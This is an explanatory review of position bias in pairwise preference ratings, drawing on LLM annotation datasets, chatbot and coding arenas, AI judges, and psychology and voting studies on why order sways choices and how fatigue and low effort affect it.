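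Each worker in the experiment had only 15 repeats, all about the same question, so it provides little evidence about individual habits. Some answers must also have become familiar over 30 comparisons. Across all workers, though, there were enough repeats to detect a moderate bias, and adding the missing count would be enough to make this a usable measurement.

### Arenas and coding assistants

Public arenas have far more votes than these annotation projects, but later versions of the data do not always record where each response appeared on the voter's screen. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, the study with an almost perfect 50–50 split among humans, took 27,734 pairs from the preference datasets Community Alignment, PRISM and LMArena 100k (which contains votes from Chatbot Arena). It randomly labelled one response in each pair A and the other B after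 people had already chosen. This shuffling would produce an even split even if people were biased, so the human 50% is not evidence that they are unbiased.

Arena operators know which response was on which side, so they can estimate the effect directly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application. The application occasionally invites users to compare the model they are already talking to with a randomly selected opponent. The two answers appear side by side as the models generate them, and the user can choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad".

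The ranking model adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula before correcting for style. One is a constant, which plays the same role as γ because the model predicts whether the left response wins. The other indicates which answer came from the user's current model. Separating the two is sensible because people might favour a familiar style whichever side it appears on. Scale AI reports the resulting ranks and scores but not the constant's value.

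Its figures on response length give partial evidence about side bias. The left response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the right one, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If side made no difference and the same mix of models appeared on each side, the right response should also win 67% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens longer. Since the left response won 20% of those comparisons, the remaining 13% would be ties. A tie rate above 13% would imply a lean toward the left, and a rate below 13% a lean toward the right.

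A few people who always click left could not much influence an estimate from this arena, because users with fewer than 20 comparisons in their history account for 95.3% of all comparisons. This is an advantage over most annotation data. However, the estimate would describe casual users who can declare a tie, not paid raters who must pick a response.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built an extension for a popular code editor that shows programmers completions from two models, one above the other, as they work. Pressing tab accepts the top completion and pressing shift+tab accepts the bottom one. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. A programmer who likes neither can keep typing. The extension waits until both completions are ready before showing them, so the faster model doesn't get a head start, and it chooses at random which goes on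 top.

Chi and colleagues randomised the order of the completions to keep any preference for the top one from affecting their leaderboard, which uses a Bradley–Terry model with no term for position. Because the order was random, the share of votes for the top completion measures the whole effect of being on top. They collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months, enough to detect a share of about 51.3% with 80% power if the votes were independent.

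Even a reliable figure from Copilot Arena would be hard to apply to ordinary raters. Users accept the top completion with tab, which is the easier shortcut and the key programmers already use to accept suggestions, so a preference for the top completion could reflect habit as much as judgment about the code. Swapping the shortcuts for half of the users would separate these two effects. The extension also served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and only a small minority of them led to votes. The median vote took seven seconds, however, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that people looked at both completions before accepting one.

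Speech and image arenas could report the same kind of rate. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken-conversation models, subtracts the bottom response's share of wins from the top response's share. It then uses a permutation test, which compares this difference with those from many random reshufflings, to judge whether it is larger than chance would explain. For audio, listening order would matter too, because people have to play the clips one after the other even when both are visible at once.

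### AI judges vary more

AI judges range from nearly balanced to almost entirely dependent on position. In the shuffled data of *Automated Concept Discovery*, GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. *PerSo* found that 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second, choosing it up to 65.5% of the time. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel of smaller open models chose the first position 77.8% of the time, and in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which covers older models, the rate ranged from 11% to 92%. The closest comparison with the 20% that Koo and colleagues found in people comes from the swapped pairs of Mikhailov and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever response came first in both orders 45.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5 favoured neither position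 in both orders more than 6.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 2.2%. These judges could declare ties and saw different pairs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The results still suggest that the better AI judges, even ones now behind the frontier, can be less affected by order than the crowd workers of 2023 were.

### The human figures side by side

In the table below, only the result from Koo and colleagues comes from a design that separates the effect of position from that of quality, and it doesn't show which position people favored. The other results are counts that position may have influenced. The first-choice rates exclude ties, and the rate for code is estimated from the mean preference.

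| Study | Layout | Sample | Direction and size | Clean measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Responses 1 and 2, no "equally good" option | 9,125 tasks, usually three scores combined | Toward the second; first-choice rate 46.7% | No, stronger models may have been second more often |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, all | Same | 40,476 comparisons | None overall; mean −0.003 | No, opposite leans cancel |
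| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Same | 8,857 comparisons | Toward the first; mean −0.128, or roughly 53–54% | No, model placement may have been uneven |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Responses A and B, "none" allowed | 720 pairs, two annotators each | Toward A; about 54% | No, separate ratings also favour the A responses |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Responses A and B, ties allowed | 2,205 pairs, one annotator each | Toward A; 58–64%, except on safety | No, one order only and no random assignment described |
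| Koo and colleagues | Answers opened in turn, A then B, no ties | 375 pairs in both orders, 75 workers | Direction not given; 20% of pairs in the worse direction, so the favoured position won 50–60% overall | Yes in design, but half of the result is missing |
| *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* | Different screens, labels shuffled afterwards | 27,734 pairs | None; almost exactly 50% | No, the shuffling guarantees this result |

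## Why does position change a judgment, and which side gains?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how order could change a choice. Some predict an advantage for the first option, some for the last, and one for the first of two good options but the second of two bad ones. Nearly all the experiments used gum, wine, music, pictures or short labels, so these explanations may not apply to long written answers.

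Most explanations assume that people take in one option before the other, which is true even when both are on the screen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* describes how the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel came to see position effects this way. People can see a whole menu at once, but they read it item by item, so an item's position on the page affects when they read it.

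### A head start for the first option

In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) tested whether people automatically favour what they meet first. An experimenter approached 207 adults at a Boston train station, put two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard one after the other, and let each person keep the piece they took. Each brand came first equally often. When people had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece. When they were told to think about it, 51% took the first piece.

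Carney and Banaji conclude that the preference for firsts is automatic and that deliberation can override it, but the difference between their two groups is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Their test statistic implies that 113 people chose quickly and 94 took their time. With groups of that size, a gap as large as 11 points would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the 51% among those who took their time is compatible with a true rate between about 41% and 61%.

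People might choose the first option because coming first makes them like it more, or because it makes their reaction stronger, whether good or bad. If it only strengthens reactions, a bad option should do worse when it comes first. To test this, Carney and Banaji showed 31 people photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes, one after the other, and then measured how quickly participants paired each man with "better for parole" and "worse for parole". Participants associated the first man more strongly with "better", so coming first helped even though both men were violent criminals.

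This experiment was small, and its result rests on how quickly participants made associations. When participants said which man they preferred for parole, they leaned toward the one presented first, but not significantly. In a larger experiment, 123 people compared salespeople and teams. They again favoured whichever came first on the speed test, but their stated preferences showed no difference.

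Raters state their preferences, often after several minutes of reading, and Carney and Banaji found little or no effect under those conditions. I expect the first response to gain this kind of advantage mainly when raters decide from the opening lines. The advantage should be as large between two bad responses as between two good ones.

### Dulled senses and close pairs

In the paired comparisons that food companies have run for decades, people often prefer the first sample. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed a test in which 8,000 people in American shopping malls compared two chewing gums. They chewed one for 12 minutes, drank some water, waited six minutes and chewed the other. Each gum came first equally often. Of the people who tasted the gums without their wrappers, 63.4% preferred the one they chewed first, compared with 58.2% of those who saw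 the brand.

When Hunt's participants said which gum stuck more to their teeth, they named the second more often, 57% of the time in the unbranded group. The first gum therefore also did better on a question where being named was a drawback, so a habit of answering "the first one" does not explain its advantage well. However, nearly half of the participants had no answer to that question.

One explanation is physical. Dean, who found the same preference for the first sample with fried foods and soft drinks in 1980, suggested that the first sample dulls the palate. Mitchell had proposed nearly the opposite for whiskey in 1956, arguing that the first sip leaves a trace in the nervous system that makes the next one taste stronger and therefore less pleasant. When Mitchell gave half of the tasters an extra whiskey before the test pair, those tasters no longer preferred the first of the pair.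 But Hunt points out that if each sip makes the next one less pleasant, the last of the three should have been the least pleasant, and the preference should have survived.

The taste tests are more informative about when order matters. Mitchell used four pairs of whiskeys, from identical to very different, and the whiskey tasted first had a larger advantage when the pair was more alike. Day (1969) found no order bias in 15 tests of foods chosen to differ widely. In two more tests with 85 people each, Day found no bias for an obviously different pair, and a preference for one position that was not statistically significant for two samples of the same product. Neither result is strong evidence, because a test with 85 people has 80% power only if the true first-choice rate is about 65%.

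The difficulty of telling samples apart is probably part of the explanation for order bias, but not all of it. If order matters most when samples are hard to tell apart, people with a better sense of taste should be less biased. Hunt expected women to show less bias than men for this reason, but they showed more (62.6% against 58.1%).

Reading one response does not dull the senses for the next, as tasting can, but the later response may still seem stale because two answers to the same question often make the same points. A rater can at least look back and see that the earlier response made those points too, whereas a taster cannot try the second gum with a fresh tongue. The finding about close pairs should transfer more easily to text, because two responses from the same model that differ in a few sentences are comparable to Mitchell's identical whiskeys.

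### When good and bad pairs lean opposite ways

The direction of the bias can also depend on how attractive the options are. Swedish psychologists gave people printed pairs such as apple and pear, or headache and stomach ache. Each pair had one item at each margin of the page, with statements between them ranging from "I like much more than" to "I like much less than". People tended to favour the left item when both were attractive and the right item when both were unattractive, a pattern that a constant advantage for one side cannot produce.

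The psychologists explain it with a formula in which the two items have unequal influence on the comparison. Leaving out a scale factor and a constant for any fixed lean, it is

$$D = s_1(\psi_1 - R) - s_2(\psi_2 - R)$$

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are how good the two items seem, and *R* is a reference level, roughly where something seems neither good nor bad. The weights *s*₁ and *s*₂ are how much each item influences the judgment. When *D* is positive, the person leans toward the first item. If the items seem equally good, at a level ψ, the formula reduces to (*s*₁ − *s*₂)(ψ − *R*), which changes sign when ψ falls below *R*.

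For example, take a ten-point scale with *R* = 5 and weights of 1 for the first response and 0.8 for the second.

| First response | Second response | *D* | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | First |
| 2 | 2 | −3 + 2.4 = −0.6 | Second |
| 8 | 2 | 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 | First, the better one |
| 2 | 8 | −3 − 2.4 = −5.4 | Second, the better one |

The rater notices the first response's merits more when both responses are good, and its faults more when both are bad. In the lopsided pair, the two scores are equally far from the reference level, so the better response wins by the same margin in either order. In general, the order effect depends on the pair's average quality. The order parameter γ would be positive for good pairs and negative for bad ones, and might average to zero across a dataset containing both.

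One item may have more weight because of how the comparison is worded. In the original experiment, the left item was the subject of every statement ("apple I like more than pear"), so people may have been judging it against the right one as a standard. A follow-up in 2013 tested whether this wording or the position on the page caused the difference in weight. In one experiment, 168 students again saw the items side by side, but with arrows pointing to the preferred item instead of statements that started from the left one. The average weights were almost identical (0.756 on the left and 0.761 on the right), and the pattern disappeared. In another, 174 students saw one item above the other, with the original statements between them. The upper item had more weight (0.72 against 0.65), and the pattern returned, with "upper" in place of "left".

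The wording of the answers therefore explains the results better than position does, although the psychologists did not test a vertical layout with arrows. On a rating screen, a scale from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to "Response 1 is much worse than Response 2" makes Response 1 the subject of every option. If the finding carries over to text, such a scale could create an order effect that a neutral question ("Which response is better?") would not.

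The weights reversed when the same research group presented items one after another. Eighty students listened to pairs of one-second jingles, and the second jingle had more weight in their judgments (5.8 against 4.2, on a different scale). The students tended to prefer the second of two jingles they liked and the first of two they disliked. Overall, they chose the first and second about equally often, so counting their choices would have missed the effect. Colour patterns shown one after another had the same effect, but it was weaker (5.3 against 4.7). When the patterns appeared side by side, chance could explain the difference in weights.

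Memory may explain the jingle results. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, argue that as people's memory of an earlier option fades, their judgment of it drifts toward the average for its category, so a good option seems less good and a bad one less bad. A smaller weight on the first item has the same effect in the formula. We might therefore see this pattern among raters who read responses one at a time and cannot go back, particularly if the responses are long.

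### The favourite and the newcomer

In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people two to five glasses of wine, one at a time, and asked for their favourite at the end. Participants thought the wines were different, but every glass held the same wine. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 70% chose the first. The group was small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 82%.

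In sequences of four or five, people who knew a lot about wine also chose the last glass more often than the ones just before it. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite. Suppose the favourite wins each comparison with probability 0.7. With two wines, the first is chosen 70% of the time. With five, the first must win four comparisons, so it is chosen only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), while the last must win only one and is chosen 30% of the time. The same habit can therefore favour the first option in a short sequence and the last in a long one. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that less knowledgeable tasters made these comparisons less persistently, and so did not favour the last wine.

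Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this idea into a formal model. With probability π, a person keeps the current favourite without regard to quality, a tendency they call choice inertia. Otherwise the person compares the qualities *Q* of the two options. The chance that the newcomer wins is

$$P(\text{new}) = (1-\pi)\,\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{new}} + Q_{\text{old}}}$$

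When two options are equally good and π is zero, each wins half the time. Without inertia, Canic and Pachur's simulations showed no first-position advantage at any sequence length. For the first option to gain an advantage, the person must be reluctant to give it up, not just start with it as the favourite. To produce the 70% from the two-wine test, π would have to be 0.4.

For a pair of responses, this is mathematically the same as the position-only account with λ = π and *q* = 1, so it also predicts a bias even in very unequal pairs. With π = 0.4 and qualities of 8 and 2, the better response would be chosen 88% of the time when it comes first but only 48% when it comes second. Taste tests with obviously different products showed nothing close to that gap, which suggests that people give up a favourite more readily when the next option is plainly better.

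The advantage of later items in long sequences cannot arise in an ordinary pairwise comparison, where only one response follows the first. It could arise when a rater reads four or five responses and picks the best, so a bias measured in one format may not apply to the other.

### Does the left option get more viewing time?

People may give more weight to a response they study more closely. Ryan, Krucien and Hermens, in *The eyes have it*, tracked the eyes of 58 current and former students choosing between two health programmes. The programmes appeared as two columns in a table, with seven features such as cost, time and expected weight loss, and participants had no time limit. About half of them saw the programmes with their sides switched, so a difference between left and right was less likely to come from the programmes themselves.

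Participants looked at the features on the left 16% longer on average. This estimate comes from a model of the logarithm of viewing time for each table cell, in which the coefficient for the left side was 0.146 (*e*^0.146 ≈ 1.16). It describes viewing time, not how often people chose the left programme. If it applied to total viewing time, the left programme would get about 54 seconds out of every 100. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the difference may explain why surveys of this kind often find a constant lean in people's choices, but their models of choice include no term for the left side.

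Inferring a preference from the viewing time would be risky, because people look longer at things they already like. Longer viewing may also expose more faults. If attention gives a response more weight, as in the Swedish formula, the left response should gain when both responses are good and lose when both are bad.

The table also made it easy to compare the programmes feature by feature. Ryan and colleagues found that participants leaned toward reading it this way in 89% of the tasks, after allowing for the number of rows and columns. Two essays have no matching rows, so a rater is more likely to read one for a while before turning to the other, which might make the difference in attention larger than it was in the table. Vertical position had a stronger effect than side. Participants looked at the top two rows 30% longer than the middle ones, and at the bottom two 16% less. When one response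 is above the other, raters could similarly give the upper one more attention, although a response is much longer than a table row.

### What changes when people can look back

Wine tasters and listeners had to rely on memory, but most raters can return to either response before deciding. Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020), in *Order matters*, come closest to testing whether being able to return removes the bias. Participants first rated foods, films and music albums individually. They then browsed sets of three to six items, viewing one item at a time, and picked their favourite from each set. The researchers recorded how often people chose the item they had rated highest, and whether this depended on its place in the sequence.

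They ran three versions with different participants:

| At the moment of choice | Participants analysed | Change in the chance of choosing the best item, per later position |
|---|---|---|
| All items hidden | 29 | −1.5 percentage points |
| Hidden, but a click reveals one at a time | 27 | −2.0 percentage points |
| All items visible | 33 | −0.4 percentage points, not significant |

Hu and colleagues explain the effect by suggesting that people silently compare each new item with the best so far, and that the winner rises a little in their estimation while the loser falls. A good item that appears early wins more of these comparisons and so gains more. A bad item doesn't benefit from appearing early, since it loses to whatever comes next.

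The effect seems to disappear when everything is visible, but this is uncertain because the three groups were small and the gap between −2.0 and −0.4 could be due to chance. The sets also contained at least three items, so the bonus had more opportunities to build up than it would in a pair.

The version with clicks may be the most relevant to raters. People could check any item again but did so in only 12% of trials. A rater comparing two long responses can also go back, but scrolling and rereading take much longer than a click, and the option to reread removes the memory problem only for raters who use it.

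*Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* provides more direct evidence that memory plays a part. Participants chose their favourites from sequences of artworks. A distracting task between the artworks weakened the advantage of early ones, while a delay with a distraction after the last artwork weakened the advantage of late ones. Canic and Pachur had proposed such a delay as a critical test, reasoning that a smaller late advantage would show that memory contributes. This suggests that the time between reading and deciding could matter for raters, because someone who has just finished the second response remembers it better than someone who has since spent five minutes checking facts.

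### Good pairs, bad pairs and unequal pairs

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for responses of different quality. Some of the entries below, particularly in the last column, are my extrapolations to text. I assume that both responses in an unequal pair are about equally far from average.

| Explanation | Two good responses | Two bad responses | One much better than the other |
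|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic liking for the first | First gains | First gains | Little effect |
| Later response seems stale | First gains | First gains | Little effect |
| Fading memory of the first | Second gains | First gains | Little effect |
| More weight on the first, from wording or attention | First gains | Second gains | Little effect |
| Inertia that ignores quality | First gains | First gains | First gains |

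Researchers could test these predictions with ordinary preference data if the order was random and each response also had a separate quality rating. The ratings should come from people who saw the responses individually, as in the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev. Researchers would then sort the pairs into those where both responses are good, both are bad, or the two are unequal in quality, and calculate how often people chose the first response in each group.

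Several causes may affect the same rater at once. A rater might read the first response more carefully but remember the second one better, so that the two effects partly cancel. Raters who pick a side to save effort would add another bias. The net effect could also depend on the length of the responses, the wording of the question and whether both responses stay on the screen. The direction is therefore hard to predict from theory alone. The wine tasters and the jingle listeners both compared pleasant things one after another, yet the tasters favoured the first and the listeners the second.

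The largest collection of results that Hunt reviews has no single direction either. In 1972, Penny and two colleagues counted which product did better in 463 paired tests. The first led by at least two percentage points in 145, the second did in 165, and 153 showed no difference. In the food tests, the second product led more often, by 115 to 60. Subtracting these leaves 216 tests of household products and toiletries, in which the first led more often, by 85 to 50. Penny and colleagues did not report how many people took part in each test, so many of these leads may be noise. Noise alone is unlikely to explain either split, though, because it would favour each position about equally often.

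If the direction of the bias can change between soup and soap, it can plausibly change between coding answers and poems, or between responses shown together and responses shown in turn. A team that finds a bias toward the first response on one task should not assume the next task has the same bias without measuring it.

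## Does the bias grow when raters are tired or make little effort?

Position bias probably grows when raters make little effort. Some online raters click the same side whatever they see, and voters favour the first name on the ballot most in contests that attract little attention. The evidence on tiredness is mixed. Voters favour the first name more after making many earlier decisions, but Danish travellers answering a series of questions leaned toward the left option most in the first question. None of these people were comparing responses from language models, so the findings apply to raters who do only as far as the work is similar.

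### Raters who click one side

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, searched four sets of crowdsourced comparisons for raters who favour a side. They describe two kinds. "The bad" click the same side every time without looking at the items, so they can collect their pay quickly. Some may be computer programs posing as people. "The ugly" judge normally when two items clearly differ, but click a favourite side when a pair is confusing or when they are tired. Their mixed behaviour makes them much harder to recognise than raters who always click one side, who can be spotted from their click counts.

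Their model gives each rater a separate position term. When rater *a* compares item *i* on the left with item *j* on the right,

$$Y = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma_a + \varepsilon$$

*Y* is 1 if the rater picks the left item and −1 if they pick the right one. The θs are the items' scores, which are the same for all raters. This rater's lean toward the left is γₐ, and ε is random error. The model is linear, so γₐ is not in log-odds like the γ of the Bradley–Terry model. Between two equally good items, a rater with a γₐ of 0.5 picks the left one 75% of the time, and a rater with a γₐ of 1 always picks it.

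In this model, a mild habit of favoring one side differs from always clicking that side only in the size of γₐ, so Xu and colleagues afterwards use click counts to tell the two kinds of rater apart. They also assume that γₐ is exactly zero for most raters, so the method is suited to finding unusual individuals but not to measuring a small bias that all raters share.

### How the method limits false alarms

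Because testing hundreds of raters one by one would produce many false alarms, Xu and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged raters who are not actually biased. They set the limit at 10% and use a technique called a knockoff filter:

1. For each rater, the program adds a decoy position term to the model. It builds the decoy without using the rater's choices, but gives it the same statistical overlap with the items and the other raters as the real term has.
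2. The program fits the real terms and the decoys together. It starts with all of them at zero and gradually loosens a penalty that keeps them there, so the terms that explain the most become non-zero first.
3. It records whether each rater's real term or decoy entered first, and how early. For an unbiased rater, either is equally likely to be first.
4. It flags raters whose real terms entered first and early enough. To decide what counts as early enough, it uses the decoys that beat their real terms as an estimate of the false alarms.

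Suppose that above some cut-off, 20 real terms beat their decoys and two decoys beat their real terms. Since unbiased raters produce both results equally often, about two of the 20 real terms, or 10%, probably belong to unbiased raters. The program lowers the cut-off as far as it can while keeping this share at or below 10%. It then fits the model again with position terms only for the flagged raters.

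Xu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated choices from 150 raters, 50 of them biased. It found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and between 9% and 13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased. A stricter version of the filter adds one to the count of decoys, so it cannot flag fewer than ten raters at the 10% setting. The filter flagged only six raters in one of the real datasets, so the researchers must have used the looser version. The looser version's guarantee is weak for short lists and would allow one or two of the six to be unbiased.

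### Whom it flagged

The raters judged which of two photographs showed the older person, which of two texts was harder to read, which of two colleges was more attractive to attend, and which of two versions of an image had better quality. For image quality, Xu and colleagues list the flagged raters for only one of the 15 original images.

| Task | Comparisons | Raters | Flagged | Clicked only one side | Leaned left | Leaned right |
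|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14,011 | 94 | 17 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading level | 8,000 | 346 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Colleges | 8,823 | 340 | 36 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
| Image quality, one original | Part of 52,043 | Some of 342 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 0 |

Some raters clearly favored one side. In the college data, one rater clicked left all 148 times and another clicked right all 34 times. In the age data, one rater chose left 191 times and right 9 times, and another chose left 90 times and right 270 times. The evidence is weaker for other flagged raters, such as a college rater with 13 left clicks and 9 right clicks. The filter even flagged a college rater who made only one choice, which is too few to show a habit. At a 10% false discovery rate, three or four of the 36 flagged college raters could be unbiased.

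Some of these raters favoured the left and others the right, so their effects on the totals partly cancelled out. The 17 flagged age raters clicked left 1,096 times and right 549 times. If everyone else had split evenly, the left side would have won 52% of the age comparisons. The same calculation gives about 52% for the college comparisons, even though the 36 flagged raters made nearly a quarter of those choices.

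The researchers could check the method on the age data because they knew the true ages of the people in the photographs. After the correction for flagged raters, several closely matched photographs changed places in the ranking, and the new order agreed better with the true ages. Any small change to the data reorders close items before distant ones, so this result does not quite support Xu and colleagues' further inference that people click by side mainly when pairs are close.

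In the image-quality task, all 20 flagged raters leaned left. Xu and colleagues went back to the crowdsourcing site and found that the left button was already selected when each pair appeared, so a rater who wanted to finish quickly could leave it as it was. Some flagged raters leaned right on the other tasks, and the preselected button is a good explanation for why none did on this one. It also means that laziness need not favour the response people read first, because raters who want to save effort choose whatever the screen makes easiest. A designer can remove this shortcut by leaving both buttons unselected.

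Two raters in the reading-level data each chose the left text in all six of their pairs, but the filter flagged only one of them. The unflagged rater's choices agreed with the overall ranking in five pairs, so the harder text was probably on the left most of the time. The flagged rater's choices agreed in three, which is the average for someone who ignores the texts, though six choices are very little evidence for calling anyone careless. A simple limit on the share of left clicks would have treated the two raters alike. It would also flag some careful raters, since the better item is on the same side in all six of a rater's pairs about once in 32 times.

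Xu and colleagues name tiredness as a cause of one-sided clicking, but they did not measure it. Their model keeps γₐ constant across all of a rater's choices, and they report only totals. One age rater clicked left 213 times and right 66 times. This rater may have favoured the left about three-quarters of the time throughout, or may have judged the first 132 pairs carefully, choosing each side 66 times, and then clicked left 147 times in a row. Both patterns produce the same totals, but only the second would suggest fatigue.

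### Taking the first acceptable answer

According to a theory from survey research, people who want to save effort consider the options in order and stop at the first one that seems acceptable, rather than considering them all and picking the best. This is called satisficing. It should favour the first option when the options are listed on a page. When an interviewer reads them aloud, the last option should gain instead, because each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the one before.

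A satisficing rater might read the first response properly, find nothing wrong with it, and choose it after only a glance at the second. This differs from answering by position alone, because the rater would still move on to the second response if the first were nonsense. Such a rater would pass the usual attention check, a pair in which one response is obviously bad, whichever side the bad one is on. Someone who always clicks left would fail half of these checks. A check for satisficing would need an acceptable first response and a much better second one.

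Elections provide large-scale evidence of this behaviour. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, studied 23,000 local elections in California, where officials draw letters of the alphabet at random to decide the order of names on the ballot. Being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.51 percentage points on average. The gain was two to three times as large for candidates whose listed job suited the office, such as teachers running for a school board or city officials running for the city council. This fits voters who read down the list and stop at the first candidate who looks qualified, because voters who ticked the first name without reading it would have given every candidate the same bonus.

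The advantage was also larger for offices that attract less attention. Firoozi and Carney measured public interest by the number of Google searches for each type of office. Their model predicts a first-place gain of 2.3 points for the least-searched offices and approximately none for the most-searched. Miller and Krosnick (1998) had found a similar pattern in the 1992 elections in Ohio. Name order had a reliable effect in 48% of 118 contests. The effect nearly always favoured the first candidate, was 2.5% on average, and was larger in contests with little publicity.

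Voters in an obscure contest lack both information and motivation, and these studies can't fully separate the effects of the two. A rater has the information on the screen, in the two responses, but reading it takes effort. Raters are most like these voters when the subject is unfamiliar. A rater who knows no chemistry would have to look up several facts to choose between two chemistry answers, and may settle for the first one that sounds right.

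Speed is another sign of low effort. In web surveys, early options seem to gain the most among people with little formal education who finish quickly, and only on some kinds of rating scale. *Effects of design in web surveys* (2008) found that experienced members of a survey panel finished sooner than newcomers and picked the first answer option more often, which suggests that they had learned to take shortcuts. Professional raters resemble the experienced group, so practice may not make them less biased.

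Fast ratings don't necessarily indicate low effort, though. Experienced people may be fast because they are skilled, and raters spend less time on pairs with an obvious winner. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who must hurry. Carney and Banaji did this in their bubble-gum experiment, but their groups were too small to show whether hurrying increases the bias.

### Later on the ballot

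The best evidence that fatigue increases position bias comes from *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016). Ballots in different places contain different numbers of local questions, so the same contest can come early for some voters and late for others. Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters who had faced more decisions before reaching a contest were more likely to choose the first-listed candidate.

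The same voters were also more likely to leave the contest blank. This makes the result for first-listed candidates harder to interpret, because the people who still vote late on a long ballot are not representative of those who started. If the most tired voters abstain, the effect on the rest may understate how much fatigue would change everyone's choices. Raters in forced-choice tasks can't leave a pair blank, so those who would have abstained must choose a response. The bias could therefore grow more in a rating task than on a ballot, particularly if raters can't declare a tie.

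Ballots are also an imperfect comparison for rating sessions. Voters can decide at home before they begin, and each contest involves only a few names and job titles, whereas raters cannot prepare and may have to read a thousand words before every choice. The ballot results still show that making earlier decisions can push people toward the first option even when the choice itself stays the same.

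### When the first task shows the most bias

Transport researchers often ask people to make a series of hypothetical choices, such as between a fast, expensive journey and a slow, cheap one. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) looked for signs of fatigue in five such surveys. Each person saw the questions in a different random order, so later questions were no harder on average than earlier ones.

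One of the surveys is especially useful because its two options had no names and differed only in time and cost. More than 2,000 Danish commuters and other travellers answered up to eight questions each. Hess and colleagues noticed that people favoured the left option, so they added a constant for it to their model. Among the non-commuters, this constant was so large in the first question that journey time had no significant effect on the choice, but it then dropped quickly. Across the eight questions, the constant fell significantly in both groups, whereas fatigue would have made it rise.

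The share of people who picked the left option in that first question is uncertain, but among the non-commuters it was no higher than about 70%. A higher share would have made their answers easier to predict than the model's fit shows they were. Hess and colleagues suggest that people simplify an unfamiliar first task by taking the first option. If raters do the same, their first few comparisons could be the most biased of the session, and a team could use those as practice and discard them.

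The other four surveys do not isolate the effect of position as cleanly. In the Sydney survey, for example, the first option was always the person's current journey, so a preference for it could come from habit. However, Hess and colleagues also estimated how strongly time and cost influenced choices at each point in the surveys. Tired people who answer carelessly should give less weight to both. The influence of time and cost had declined in this way in an often-cited 1994 experiment, but it did not decline consistently in any of the five surveys, and in some it grew.

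The Danish participants answered eight to sixteen questions about travel, which is a short task compared with a day of rating. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators spent 12 minutes on each pair, so 16 pairs would take them more than three hours. The Danish result is good evidence that bias can fall as people learn a task, but weak evidence about what happens after several hours of rating.

The experiment with sequences of artworks in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* lasted longer, with sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. Participants viewed 36 sets of five images and picked a favourite from each set without being able to see the images again. In the first half of the session, they chose the first image 25% of the time when nothing distracted them between images and 21% of the time when they had to do a small letter task. In the second half, the figure without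 distraction fell to 18%. Some participants said they had become tired or bored by then.

An even split among five images would give each about 20%, so the first image's advantage had disappeared, probably because it depended on effort. Many participants said they had mentally rehearsed the images in order, which helps the early ones most, and tired people rehearse less. In a second experiment with 112 people, the first image was not clearly chosen less often in the later trials. In both experiments, though, people chose the last image and the "no preference" option more often as the session went on.

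Fatigue should weaken a bias toward the first response that comes from thinking hard about it, and strengthen one that comes from neglecting the second. Raters who can see both responses have little reason to rehearse the first in memory, so fatigue seems more likely to increase their bias toward it. When responses appear one at a time, tired raters might instead shift toward favoring the one they read last.

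### Direction or noise?

Suppose that fatigue raises the share of position-only answers from 5% to 20%, and that nine in ten of them go to the first response. By the formula for position-only answers, the first-choice rate rises from 52% to 58%:

$$0.5 + 0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.52, \qquad 0.5 + 0.20 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.58$$

Tired raters might instead choose at random, which would make their answers less reliable without favouring either position. The table shows both possibilities for pairs in which a careful rater would choose the better response 88% of the time, with each response shown first equally often.

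| Share of answers that ignore content | Where those answers go | First-choice rate | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nine in ten to the first | 52% | 86% |
| 20% | Nine in ten to the first | 58% | 80% |
| 5% | Half to each | 50% | 86% |
| 20% | Half to each | 50% | 80% |

The better response's win rate falls by the same amount whether or not position bias is the cause, but the rate at which raters choose the first response differs. A project team that monitors only accuracy or agreement between raters would therefore notice that quality was falling but not whether position was responsible.

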